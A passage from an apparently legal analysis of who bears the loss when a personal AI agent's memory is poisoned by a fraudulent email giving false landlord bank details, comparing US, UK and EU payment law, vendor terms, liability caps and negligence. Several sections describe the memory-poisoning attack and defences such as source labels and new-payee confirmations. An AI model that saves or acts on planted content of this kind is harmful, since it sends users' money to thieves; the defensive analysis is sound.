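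The answer could depend on where the agent runs. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the tenant can furnish access to a vendor but not to an agent. If a cloud service stores the tenant's password, an organisation holds it and the exception fits fairly well. If the tenant runs OpenClaw at home and keeps the password on the same machine, nobody else holds it. A court would then have to decide who initiated the payment. If the thief did, the bank pays. If the tenant did, using the agent as a tool, the payment was authorised and the exception is irrelevant.

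The tenant might also try to claim the refund from the vendor, because Regulation E applies to more than banks. A company can count as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers, which is how some payment apps come under the rules. A vendor that issues its own payment credential to the user might meet that test and would then have refund duties, but one that only types the customer's own password into a bank's website probably doesn't. This argument is untested, but if it succeeded, the loss would fall on the company that controls the memory.

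Whatever the answer, a user who discovers a planted belief in the agent should tell the bank at once that the agent may no longer make payments. The exception does not protect the bank after that notice.

### The banks' new terms

JPMorgan Chase acted first, by blocking agents. On 13 October 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not give every outside agent access. According to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), JPMorgan rejects agents that obtain customers' banking credentials but still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking. In open banking, an intermediary connects to the bank without using the customer's password. Meta's Muse reads balances and transactions through one such intermediary, Plaid. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) lists six firms that had restricted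 outside agents by 26 October: JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* summarises terms that took effect on 24 November. Requests that arrive through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank may block such tools. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), citing reporting by *Wired*, adds that under the full terms Wells Fargo has no duty to check whether an agent is acting within the customer's permission, and that the customer is liable even if the agent misreads an instruction, unless a consumer protection statute provides otherwise.

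Citi's new terms apparently go further. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report that Citi customers are responsible even when an outside tool leaks their credentials or criminals hack it. Customers who use Citi's own agents don't take on this extra liability. PNC changed its terms on 18 November and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. By the end of the month, JPMorgan was also warning customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes, according to *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

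This approach predates AI agents. An earlier version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, which had no clause on AI, already treated any access with valid codes as "duly authorized" and barred customers from letting anyone else use the codes.

For consumer accounts, such clauses probably protect the bank less than they appear to. The Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, and under the commentary no contract can raise the customer's liability above the limits in Regulation E. In its 2021 answers, the CFPB addressed almost exactly this situation, saying that a bank can't rely on a term that removes the protection because the customer shared account information with a third party. Wells Fargo seems to accept this, since its terms carve out statutory protections. The bank wins if the furnished-access exception covers the tenant's agent and loses if it doesn't, regardless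 of the new terms.

The reported Citi clause on hacking looks the most open to legal challenge. A customer has not furnished anything to a criminal who steals a password from a vendor's server, so the resulting transfer is unauthorised on an ordinary reading of the Act. The law is less clear when the hacking takes the form of memory poisoning, as the rent case shows.

The clauses can still matter. They may be enforceable for wires and business accounts, which the Act doesn't cover. They may also discourage customers with good claims from making them.

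### The arguments for and against the banks

The banks' main argument is that they can see too little to catch the theft. An agent that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank would have noticed. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) adds that a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. In the rent case, the bank would see a customer paying about the usual amount near the usual date. The bank also didn't choose the agent, can't inspect its memory and earns nothing from the subscription.

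Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, concludes that AI developers should bear the losses, The Korea Daily reports. That is a reasonable position, but the new terms put the loss on the customer, who then has to recover it from a vendor whose own contract probably disclaims liability. Banks have also asked for wider safeguards. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

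Consumer advocates start from the purpose of the Act, which was to make people confident enough to use electronic payments by putting most of the risk of theft on institutions that could manage it. Customers are much less able than banks to absorb a $3,000 loss. Banks also control several defences, such as delaying a first payment to a new account or phoning the customer, and a bank that never pays for an agent's errors has less reason to use them. Advocates can also point to Citi's exemption for its own agents. A bank may well know the software it built better than other software, but the exemption also gives customers a reason to prefer that software to a competitor's.

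The advocates' lobbying complicates their legal argument. The National Consumer Law Center has long pressed Congress to extend the Act to payments that consumers make themselves after scammers trick them, which suggests that the Act doesn't cover them now. If a court regards the agent as the tenant's tool, the rent payment looks much like one of these.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were looking at the banks' liability policies. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) described the state's examination of whether major banks were shifting these losses unfairly. In October, according to Beliūnas, regulators had backed the banks' decision to block agents. The two positions are compatible, since a bank can have good security reasons to keep an agent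 out and still owe a refund when one gets in. California's leverage is uncertain because most of these banks have national charters and answer mainly to federal supervisors. The Consumer Bankers Association noted in January that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents, and it expected little quick action from Washington. Courts may therefore have to settle the matter, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

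### Credit cards and accounts made for agents

The tenant would be better protected if the agent had paid by credit card. A different federal statute, the Truth in Lending Act, caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, however late the cardholder reports it. Cardholders who report a billing error in writing within 60 days of the bill can also withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates. With a debit card or bank transfer, the money has already left the account.

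The definition of unauthorised use is narrower than Regulation E's in one respect, because it excludes charges made with apparent as well as actual authority. The commentary gives the same example of a relative who exceeds permission. But its treatment of fraud is broader, covering both a person who obtained the card by fraud and one who "otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud. The second category largely avoids the problem that the thief never had the tenant's password, although the tenant would still have to persuade a court that the thief, rather than the agent, initiated the charge.

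Card networks voluntarily add protections, including zero liability for unauthorised charges and the chargeback, which takes a disputed payment back from the merchant. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that merchants fund these protections through card fees, and that new payment channels may attract agents by being cheaper while omitting them. American Express offers purchase protection designed for agents. That kind of cover is better suited to an unwanted air purifier the agent bought than to rent it sent to a thief by bank transfer, which isn't a card purchase.

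Robinhood, an American brokerage, took another approach when it launched accounts for trading agents in May 2026. Customers keep the agent's money in a separate account, set hard spending limits and can shut the agent off with one tap. They also accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker. This term is probably more enforceable than the banks' clauses, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act largely excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell regulated securities. The customer bears the whole loss, but the separate account limits its size. If the tenant had kept $500 in such an account, an attacker could have taken no more than $500 of the tenant's money through the agent.

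The German bank Scalable Capital restricted the agent's powers instead. Hong reports that in August it opened its platform to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but customers have to approve each trade and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. A planted change to a landlord's bank details would achieve nothing there. A third option is Poppy, a protocol that Meta is developing with the company Sierra. It lets an agent identify itself and get the customer's permission. Banks that adopt it will find it harder to say that they couldn't tell the agent from the customer, but a clear record of permission is also good evidence that the customer furnished access.

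### The same payment in the United Kingdom

Britain has two refund schemes, one for payments the customer didn't authorise and one for payments that a scammer tricked the customer into making. A payment made by a compromised agent may qualify for neither.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can deduct up to £35 in some cases. The customer has to report the payment promptly and within 13 months. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

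The tenant's conduct matters more here than under Regulation E. Customers bear the whole loss if they broke their duty to keep their credentials safe, either intentionally or through gross negligence (a very serious lack of care). The bank can argue that a user who types a banking password into an unapproved agent breaks that duty intentionally, because the act is deliberate even if the user doesn't know the danger. That defence generally fails if the bank didn't apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. The tenant would be better protected with an agent that connects through a licensed payment initiation service. The law allows customers to use those services, and the bank must refund an unauthorised payment first, then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault.

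Since October 2024, the second scheme has required banks to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. It covers domestic transfers up to £85,000, and the bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Banks can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer is vulnerable.

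The rent is well under the cap, but the scheme applies when someone deceives a *consumer* into making the transfer, and the false email deceived only the agent. A bank could argue that the tenant authorised the payment by telling the agent to pay the rent, which defeats the first claim, and that nobody deceived the tenant, which defeats the second. The tenant could reasonably reply to the second point that they meant to pay the landlord and a fraudster's lie sent the money elsewhere. English criminal law had a similar problem because courts didn't think a machine could be deceived, until Parliament rewrote the fraud offences in 2006. The reimbursement rules have no equivalent provision for software.

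The outcome could depend on whether the tenant saw a confirmation screen. British banks normally require strong authentication before a payment to a new account, and the approval has to be linked to the amount and the payee. If the tenant looked at a request to pay the landlord's "new account" and approved it, the thief deceived the tenant through the agent, and the case looks like an ordinary scam. If the agent read the security code and approved the payment itself, the tenant saw nothing. So a user who approves requests without much thought may have a better claim than one who automated the approval. The bank also checks the payee's name, and would probably warn that the attacker's account didn't match the landlord's name. A tenant who saw that warning and ignored it might be grossly negligent, but a warning that only the agent received is much weaker evidence of the tenant's negligence.

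The common law offers little extra help. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must generally carry out a customer's clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. The bank must still make inquiries if the instruction comes from the customer's agent and the bank has reasonable grounds to think the agent is defrauding the customer. Even if a court extended that duty to software agents, an ordinary-looking rent payment would rarely arouse suspicion.

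### The same payment in the European Union

The British rules on unauthorised payments came from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which still applies in the member states. The tenant's liability there is limited to €50 instead of £35, with the same full liability for intentional or grossly negligent breaches. The main difference is that the directive gives scam victims no general right to a refund. If a court decides that the tenant authorised the rent payment, the bank ordinarily owes nothing as long as it sent the money to the account number it was given.

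Payee checks offer a little protection. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a euro transfer, and to warn of a mismatch. A bank that fails to do this and sends the money to the wrong account must refund it. If the bank gave the warning and the agent continued anyway, the tenant can't claim a refund under this rule.

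A new Payment Services Regulation will change these rules, but the directive still governs a payment made in December 2026. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025, and it will apply only after a transition period. The agreed rules require a refund when a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, provided that the customer reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. That refund would not help the tenant in the rent case, because the attacker posed as a landlord. Banks will also be liable if they lack adequate fraud prevention.

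Another part of the deal may matter more. According to the Parliament's summary, it treats a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes as unauthorised and makes the bank liable for the full amount. The tenant could argue that this covers the rent payment, because the tenant chose the payee and the amount and the thief changed the account. The bank would reply that the thief changed an entry in the agent's memory three weeks before any payment existed, and that nobody altered the order the bank received.

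## What the vendor's terms say and when they fail

A tenant whose bank refuses a refund will probably turn to the vendor next, since the vendor built the memory that accepted the false bank details. The vendor also wrote the contract between them. In American consumer terms, vendors typically promise nothing about how well the agent works and limit compensation to about a hundred dollars or to the fees the user has recently paid. American courts often enforce such limits. European law restricts them much more, and OpenAI's consumer terms for Europe contain no monetary cap.

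### The main American terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern its services for individuals, including ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) govern Claude and, according to Anthropic's index of policies, its agent Cowork on individual plans. Google's general terms (2026) cover most of its services. Microsoft has separate terms (2025) for its assistant, Copilot. OpenClaw uses the MIT Licence, a short text that thousands of open-source projects use.

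| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft Copilot | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 24 October 2025 | No version date |
| Warranty | None | None | None | None | None |
| Cap on liability | $100 or 12 months' fees, if greater | $100 or 6 months' fees, if greater | $200 or 12 months' fees, if greater | In a separate agreement | Excludes all liability |
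| User's responsibility | All activity under the account | All "Actions" | What the user does with the account | "Solely responsible" for actions and their results | Not mentioned |
| Indemnity owed by consumers | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Arbitration and class waiver | Yes, with 30 days to opt out | No | No | Yes | No |
| Special wording for agents | None in the general terms | Actions may contain errors, and users should check them | None in the general terms | Covers tasks done "at your request" | None |

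Some of this wording fits memory poisoning closely. OpenAI does not promise that content will be "secure or not lost or altered", a disclaimer that applies to both the tenant's landlord details and the deleted photos. Anthropic tells users not to rely on the agent's actions without independently confirming them, but the agent would be of little use to someone who did that for every payment.

The clauses on responsibility are easier to dispute. Anthropic defines "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf based on the user's inputs, and Microsoft refers to tasks done at the user's request. The dispute over whether either phrase covers a payment to a thief is much like the one over the agent's authority, except that courts tend to read unclear terms against whoever wrote them, here the vendor.

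An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a poisoned agent sends a malicious file to the tenant's friends and one of them sues the vendor, the vendor could try to recover its losses from the tenant under the indemnity in Anthropic's or Microsoft's terms. Neither indemnity has a monetary cap, although Anthropic caps its own liability to the tenant.

The consumer terms leave users room to argue that the vendor was their legal agent. Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents owe their users, compared the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026. All four put the risk on the user, but none expressly denied that the company was the user's legal agent. OpenAI's and xAI's business contracts do deny it. A consumer who claims that the vendor owed an agent's duties would still have to prove that the vendor agreed to act as their agent, but wouldn't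 have to overcome a clause denying the relationship.

### What each cap would pay

Microsoft's Copilot terms give no figure for the liability limit, but they incorporate the company's general Services Agreement, which has long limited what American customers can recover to one month's fees, or $10 if the service is free. For the tenant's $3,000 loss, the most each supplier would owe depends on the plan. The prices here are examples, and the paying users have subscribed for a full year.

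| | Free | $20 a month | $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 | $240 | $2,400 |
| Anthropic | $100 | $120 | $1,200 |
| Google | $200 | $240 | $2,400 |
| Microsoft | $10 | $20 | $200 |
| OpenClaw | $0 | Not sold | Not sold |

Someone who took out the $20 OpenAI plan a month before the theft would get at most $100, because only fees already paid count.

The tenant might get less than the cap, because other clauses exclude some types of loss entirely. OpenAI and Google exclude indirect and consequential losses. A vendor will argue that the stolen rent is a consequential loss because the fault was in the memory and the theft came later, while the tenant will argue that it is a direct loss because the payment tool paid the wrong person. Anthropic excludes direct losses as well. If a court applied that clause literally, the tenant would get nothing, so the cap would matter only if the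 court declined to apply the clause that way.

The caps can also protect companies the tenant never dealt with. OpenAI's limits also cover its suppliers and licensors, and Anthropic's cover its service providers. If a start-up used the same wording for an agent built on another company's model, and the tenant sued the model's developer for negligence, the developer could try to rely on the start-up's cap.

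Similarly, Microsoft's general agreement for British customers makes users assume all risk from third-party apps, including skills, integrations and bots.

### How the terms apply in a claim

A court first asks whether the user agreed to the terms. American courts generally look for a reasonably visible notice and an act that shows agreement, such as a click on "Sign up". In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause against people who had downloaded free software, because the terms were further down the page and the users had no reason to scroll to them. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the same court held that a passenger had agreed to an arbitration clause by registering on an uncluttered screen with a clear link to the terms. Most people who open an account with a large vendor have probably agreed to its terms in the same way, even if they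 didn't read them.

The user may have accepted the terms years before the product could pay bills. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), another appeals court held that a company can't bind customers by changing the terms on its website without telling them. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, so a subscriber who received that notice and kept using the service has probably accepted the new terms.

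It is less clear whether the exclusion of liability in OpenClaw's MIT Licence binds someone who only runs the program, because people can download it without agreeing to anything and the licence is mainly a permission to copy. The licence does at least give users notice that the software comes with no warranty.

If there is a contract with an arbitration clause, that clause comes next because it determines who decides the remaining questions. An arbitrator is a private judge whose decisions courts rarely review. The US Supreme Court held in *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006) that a judge hears objections to the arbitration clause itself and the arbitrator hears objections to the rest of the contract. A tenant who thinks OpenAI's cap is unfair would therefore normally have to persuade the arbitrator. Whoever hears the case then decides whether the disclaimer leaves any broken promise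 or other wrong to sue for, removes the excluded types of loss, and applies the cap to what remains.

Because the cap is applied last, it can make most of the earlier arguments pointless. Suppose an arbitrator finds that a vendor was negligent and that the whole $3,000 counts, in a state that uses comparative fault without a cut-off. A tenant who was 20% to blame would have a claim for $2,400 and one who was 90% to blame would have a claim for $300, but the cap on OpenAI's $20 plan would reduce both to $240.

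The tenant has some ways to avoid arbitration. OpenAI lets new users opt out within 30 days, and it allows individual claims in small claims court, which is probably the most practical route for a $3,000 claim. Anthropic's terms require disputes to go to ordinary courts in San Francisco, and Google's require ordinary courts in Santa Clara County.

The ban on class actions matters more when one attack hits many people. If a malicious add-on took $3,000 from each of 1,000 users, their losses would total $3 million, but few would pay a lawyer to pursue the $240 each could recover. California's courts used to strike down many such bans. The Supreme Court ended that in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax. It held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides California's rule.

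Arbitration clauses can still fail for other reasons. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's clause, partly because rulings in a few early cases would have bound later customers who had no say in them. OpenAI groups similar claims into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one hearing for each batch. This looks less open to that objection because the claimants in a batch are all parties to the same hearing.

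### When American courts refuse to enforce the terms

The most general defence is unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. California law, which governs the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contracts, requires some unfairness both in how the contract was made and in what it says, though a lot of one can make up for having little of the other. A take-it-or-leave-it contract usually involves some unfairness in how it was made, so the argument tends to be about whether the liability cap is too harsh.

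Courts have often enforced terms that severely limit the liability of software and online service vendors. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug led a construction company to submit a bid about $1.95 million too low. Washington's highest court enforced a clause limiting the company's compensation to the licence fee, even though Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. Courts expect more of businesses like Mortenson than of consumers, but in *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), a California appeals court also enforced a damages exclusion against an individual whose videos YouTube had removed and then restored without their comments and view counts.

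The best precedent for the tenant is a 2018 ruling in which a federal judge in California let victims of Yahoo's data breaches argue that the company's liability limits were unconscionable. They alleged that Yahoo knew its security was inadequate and did little about it, and that the limits, placed near the end of a long contract, ruled out almost every remedy. Yahoo later settled, so the ruling shows only that the argument can survive a motion to dismiss.

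A user of an OpenAI agent could make a similar case by citing Rehberger's 2024 warning about planted memories. OpenAI has a stronger defense than Yahoo had on the facts alleged against it, because OpenAI fixed the worst consequence within months and has built a separate check into dots. A vendor that received the same warning and did nothing would be more likely to be held liable.

A cap can also fail if the vendor's fault is serious enough. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from liability for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this covers caps on damages for wilful injury as well as complete exclusions. The same court held in 2007 that a release generally can't cover gross negligence. Google's own terms don't limit liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.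 A vendor that failed to stop a new kind of attack would almost never be grossly negligent, but one that ignored repeated reports of the exact attack that emptied the user's account might be.

The user injured by the false medicine schedule has a better chance of escaping the cap than the tenant does. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state applies to sales of goods, presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable. But it is doubtful that an agent running on the vendor's computers counts as goods. Where that rule doesn't apply, California lets many businesses, such as gyms, exclude liability for ordinary negligence that injures customers, but it doesn't let businesses that provide essential public services do so.

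Other states limit these clauses differently. Louisiana voids advance limits on liability for physical injury or gross fault, and Virginia's courts reject advance releases for personal injury. New York's highest court has held that neither a complete exclusion nor a nominal cap protects a grossly negligent party. Even if the contract chooses California law, a court may apply the law of the user's home state if the difference affects a fundamental policy of the home state. The result is hard to predict, and few people would pay to litigate the question over $3,000.

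### Unfair terms in the European Union

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), a Spanish mortgage case, the EU's Court of Justice said that courts should compare the term with the law that would otherwise apply, and ask whether a trader dealing fairly could expect the consumer to have agreed to it in individual negotiations. Without a cap, a vendor that broke its contract would normally owe the tenant the whole foreseeable loss. A tenant seems very unlikely to knowingly accept a €100 cap on the vendor's liability for an agent they pay to handle their rent, though they might accept it for a free one.

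An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair, including inappropriate limits on the consumer's rights when the trader performs badly, and some compulsory arbitration clauses. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) compares the terms of six AI services with the directive. All six services refused to guarantee quality and made users liable for outputs, although users can't inspect the model and get no guidance on controlling it. Pandit and colleagues consider such terms potentially unfair because they give consumers duties they can't meet. The study covers chatbots as of November 2025 and reports no court ruling on their terms. The argument about control applies even more strongly to a poisoned agent, because its output depends partly on what a stranger wrote.

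National courts have struck down comparable clauses. In 2000 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a bank's clause about interruptions to online banking because it could excuse the bank even for those caused by gross negligence. In 2018 a Paris court struck out more than 250 clauses in Twitter's terms, including limits on its liability. The court treated the users as paying customers because they supplied their data. French law conclusively presumes that a term is unfair if it reduces a consumer's compensation for a trader's breach.

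A court that finds a liability cap unfair must disregard it entirely. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the Court of Justice held that national courts may not rewrite an unfair term to make it acceptable, because traders would then risk nothing by including one. A court that rejects a €100 cap therefore can't replace it with a €1,000 cap, and the vendor is liable for the full loss if the tenant can prove a breach. EU law separately bars producers from excluding product liability by contract.

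Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the United Kingdom, OpenAI promises consumers reasonable skill and care and lets them sue in their local courts. It accepts responsibility for losses that its breach caused or that were reasonably foreseeable, but not for events beyond its reasonable control. OpenAI could argue that a thief's email is such an event. The user would reply that OpenAI controls what its agent saves from an email.

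Anthropic's terms governed by Irish law cap its liability at €100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, except where the law forbids it to limit liability. That exception may not make the cap enforceable, because the directive requires plain, intelligible language, and Pandit and colleagues criticise phrases like this for leaving consumers to work out which laws apply.

### Unfair terms in the United Kingdom

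The Consumer Rights Act 2015 keeps the directive's fairness test and bans some terms outright. No contract can exclude or limit a business's liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by negligence, so a cap would not affect the user with the false medicine schedule. The tenant's position depends largely on whether the agent is "digital content" or a service. A seller can't exclude or limit its liability for defective digital content. A service provider can't exclude liability for carelessness, but it may cap that liability at the price paid if the cap is fair. A personal agent plausibly involves both, and the courts haven't settled how to classify it.

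Two cases about gambling software show how English courts approach such terms. In *Green v Petfre* (2021), the bookmaker Betfred refused to pay about £1.7 million that a customer had won on a casino game, blaming a software fault. The High Court held that Betfred's exclusions didn't clearly cover the fault, that Betfred hadn't drawn enough attention to them, and that they were unfair under the Act. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), a fault made an online lottery game appear to show a £1 million prize when the customer had won £10. The Court of Appeal upheld the operator's terms because she had clicked to accept them and they weren't unusual or onerous. A short, prominent cap therefore has a better chance of being upheld than one buried in a long document, but a £100 limit on a product that handles rent looks onerous even when users can find it.

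A compulsory arbitration clause would almost certainly fail in the rent case, because British law automatically treats such clauses as unfair to consumers for money claims up to £5,000. Consumers can avoid arbitration on larger claims too. In *Payward v Chechetkin* (2023), the High Court refused to enforce a Californian arbitration award in favour of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken against a British customer, partly because the arbitration had bypassed his rights under the Consumer Rights Act.

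### Whether caps keep agents cheap

Vendors argue that they couldn't offer cheap agents without caps on their liability. Anthropic writes in its terms that it would not provide its services on those terms without the limits. The argument depends on how often attacks succeed. If one user in a thousand lost $3,000 a year, full compensation would cost an average of $3 per user, a small part of the $240 a year that a $20-a-month plan brings in. If one in twenty did, it would cost $150 per user. Free users would add to the cost and pay nothing towards it. Users also differ in how much they have to lose, so a single price that covered everyone's losses would make a student with $500 in the bank subsidise someone with $500,000.

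But this bargain works only if users can see the risk they are accepting. Few know that an email can change their agent's memory, and even experts find the terms hard to understand. Pandit and colleagues had two people analyse each service's terms. In 57 cases one found something the other had missed or misread, and in another 29 they gave conflicting answers. Advertising instead encourages users to rely on their agents. According to AI Agent Index's *Comet*, Perplexity promotes its browser agent for "everything that can be delegated", including "staying on top of finances". Microsoft's current terms say Copilot is for entertainment only, although ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that the company intends to change that wording. Even users who understand the risk can't easily pay to avoid it, since Loyal Agents found that paying for a better plan made no material difference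 to who carried it.

OpenAI weakens the vendors' case further by selling dots in Europe and Britain, where its consumer terms set no monetary cap on liability. A vendor can evidently sell a personal agent without such a cap, at least where it expects few claims. Removing the cap in the United States would probably cost more, because Americans sue more often than European consumers.

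## Negligence and the security a vendor could reasonably provide

The tenant's contract claim depends on what the vendor promised, and American vendors promise almost nothing. A negligence claim depends on how carefully the vendor built and ran the agent, and on whether any lack of care led to the theft.

Many American victims of AI systems will probably have to sue for negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging.

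### Whether the vendor owes a duty of care

American law doesn't generally require people to protect others from criminals, and the vendor will say that the thief created the danger. The most useful precedent against that argument is *Dittman v. UPMC*, a 2018 ruling by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania about a data breach at a large medical centre. Thieves took the social security numbers, bank details and other records of all 62,000 current and former employees, and used some of them to file fraudulent tax returns. The court held that UPMC had created a risk by collecting the records and storing them on an internet-accessible system without adequate security, so it owed the ordinary duty of reasonable care. The court rejected UPMC's argument that it had merely possessed the data.

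The vendor designed the memory, let incoming mail write to it and connected it to a payment tool, which is, if anything, more active conduct than UPMC's. The vendor can point out that UPMC required its employees to hand over their data, while the tenant chose to use an agent. It can also argue that a duty to prevent leaks is different from a duty to keep out false information. The user whose medical records leaked is in a similar position to the employees in *Dittman*, but the tenant needs a court to extend the case's reasoning slightly.

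Berlinger and Cole (2025), two lawyers writing about data-breach claims, found that jurisdictions differ on whether there is a duty to protect personal data from outside attackers. Georgia's Court of Appeals recognised such a duty for the first time in October 2025, when it revived a suit against a urology practice over a data breach that affected more than 79,000 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal* (2025). In England, the High Court in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) struck out a negligence claim against a retailer by a customer whose data hackers had taken, partly because data protection law already governed the retailer's duties.

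### Measuring carelessness with the Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a vendor has one million users, and each year attackers compromise the agents of 0.4% of them and take $3,000 from each. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.004 × $3,000, or $12 million a year. A defence costing $2 million a year would cut the rate to 0.1% and the expected loss to $3 million. Spending $2 million would prevent $9 million of losses, so leaving the defence out is careless.

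The cost of each defence has to be compared with the loss it would prevent, which is $9 million here, not the whole $12 million. If spending another $4 million would halve the remaining thefts, it would save only $1.5 million, so a careful vendor could decline to spend it. Attackers would still rob 1,000 users a year. Those users would have no negligence claim, although each would lose as much as a user robbed because a vendor was careless.

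The burden includes inconvenience to users as well as the vendor's own costs. If a million users each had to approve one extra payment a week, at ten seconds each, they would spend about 144,000 hours a year on it, worth $2.9 million at $20 an hour. If the agent asked only about new payees, and each user added three a year, the time would be worth about $170,000 a year. Annoyance to users is therefore a fair reason for a vendor to reject weekly confirmations, but a poor reason to reject confirmations limited to new payees.

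American juries rarely hear the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and English judges weigh the same factors without an equation. The probability is also hard to establish, since nobody outside the vendor knows how many of its users have been compromised. The formula still explains why some omissions look more careless than others.

A vendor can't rely entirely on industry custom to show that it took reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them at the time. If every vendor lets its agent save content from unverified mail to memory, that is some evidence that the practice is reasonable, but a court can still find it careless.

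### What each defence does to a planted belief

A vendor can try to separate instructions from data by training the model to ignore orders in incoming text, or by having one model read the email while another, which never sees the email, decides which tools to use. This should stop many disguised orders, such as the one to pay an extra $50 with every bill. It does much less about the email with the landlord's new bank details, because that email contains no order, and an agent that correctly treats it as data may still save the details.

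Recording the source of each memory deals with false facts more directly. The agent would save the new account number with a label such as "unverified email, 3 November", and a rule in ordinary software would block payments to an account known only from such a source. The text of an email can't override that rule, because the rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But the agent has to keep the label when it summarises or merges its notes, or the false details could lose it during the three weeks before the rent is due.

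The label also lets a confirmation request show where the new details came from, which the tenant needs to know to spot the fraud. The request is a small burden if it appears only for new or changed accounts, and people are more likely to read a request they rarely see.

Spending limits reduce the loss without having to detect the attack. A general limit would not stop the theft in the rent case, because it has to be at least $3,000 for the rent to go through, and the thief takes $3,000. A low limit on first payments to a new account would block the theft and still let the usual rent through. The other victims need different limits. The photos would survive if the agent could delete files only by moving them to a bin that kept them for 30 days, and the medical records would stay private if the agent could send them only to addresses the user had typed in.

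A vendor that monitors its users' agents can see patterns that no single user can. If agents belonging to 200 tenants all save the same account number as their landlord's in one week, something is wrong, and the vendor can block payments to that account. The long delay before a poisoned memory causes harm makes the attack hard for victims to notice, but it may also give the vendor weeks to spot the pattern. The drawback is that the vendor has to inspect its users' memories. Monitoring also doesn't protect people who run OpenClaw at home without a vendor, and comparing users won't reveal a thief who targets only one tenant.

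Source labels combined with a confirmation for new payees look like the strongest of these measures against false bank details. They rely on familiar engineering, and a vendor can add them without waiting for a better model. A tenant who sues should therefore allege specifically that the vendor left them out. If the tenant complains only that the agent was vulnerable to prompt injection, the vendor can reply that every agent has this weakness.

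### How often attacks still succeed

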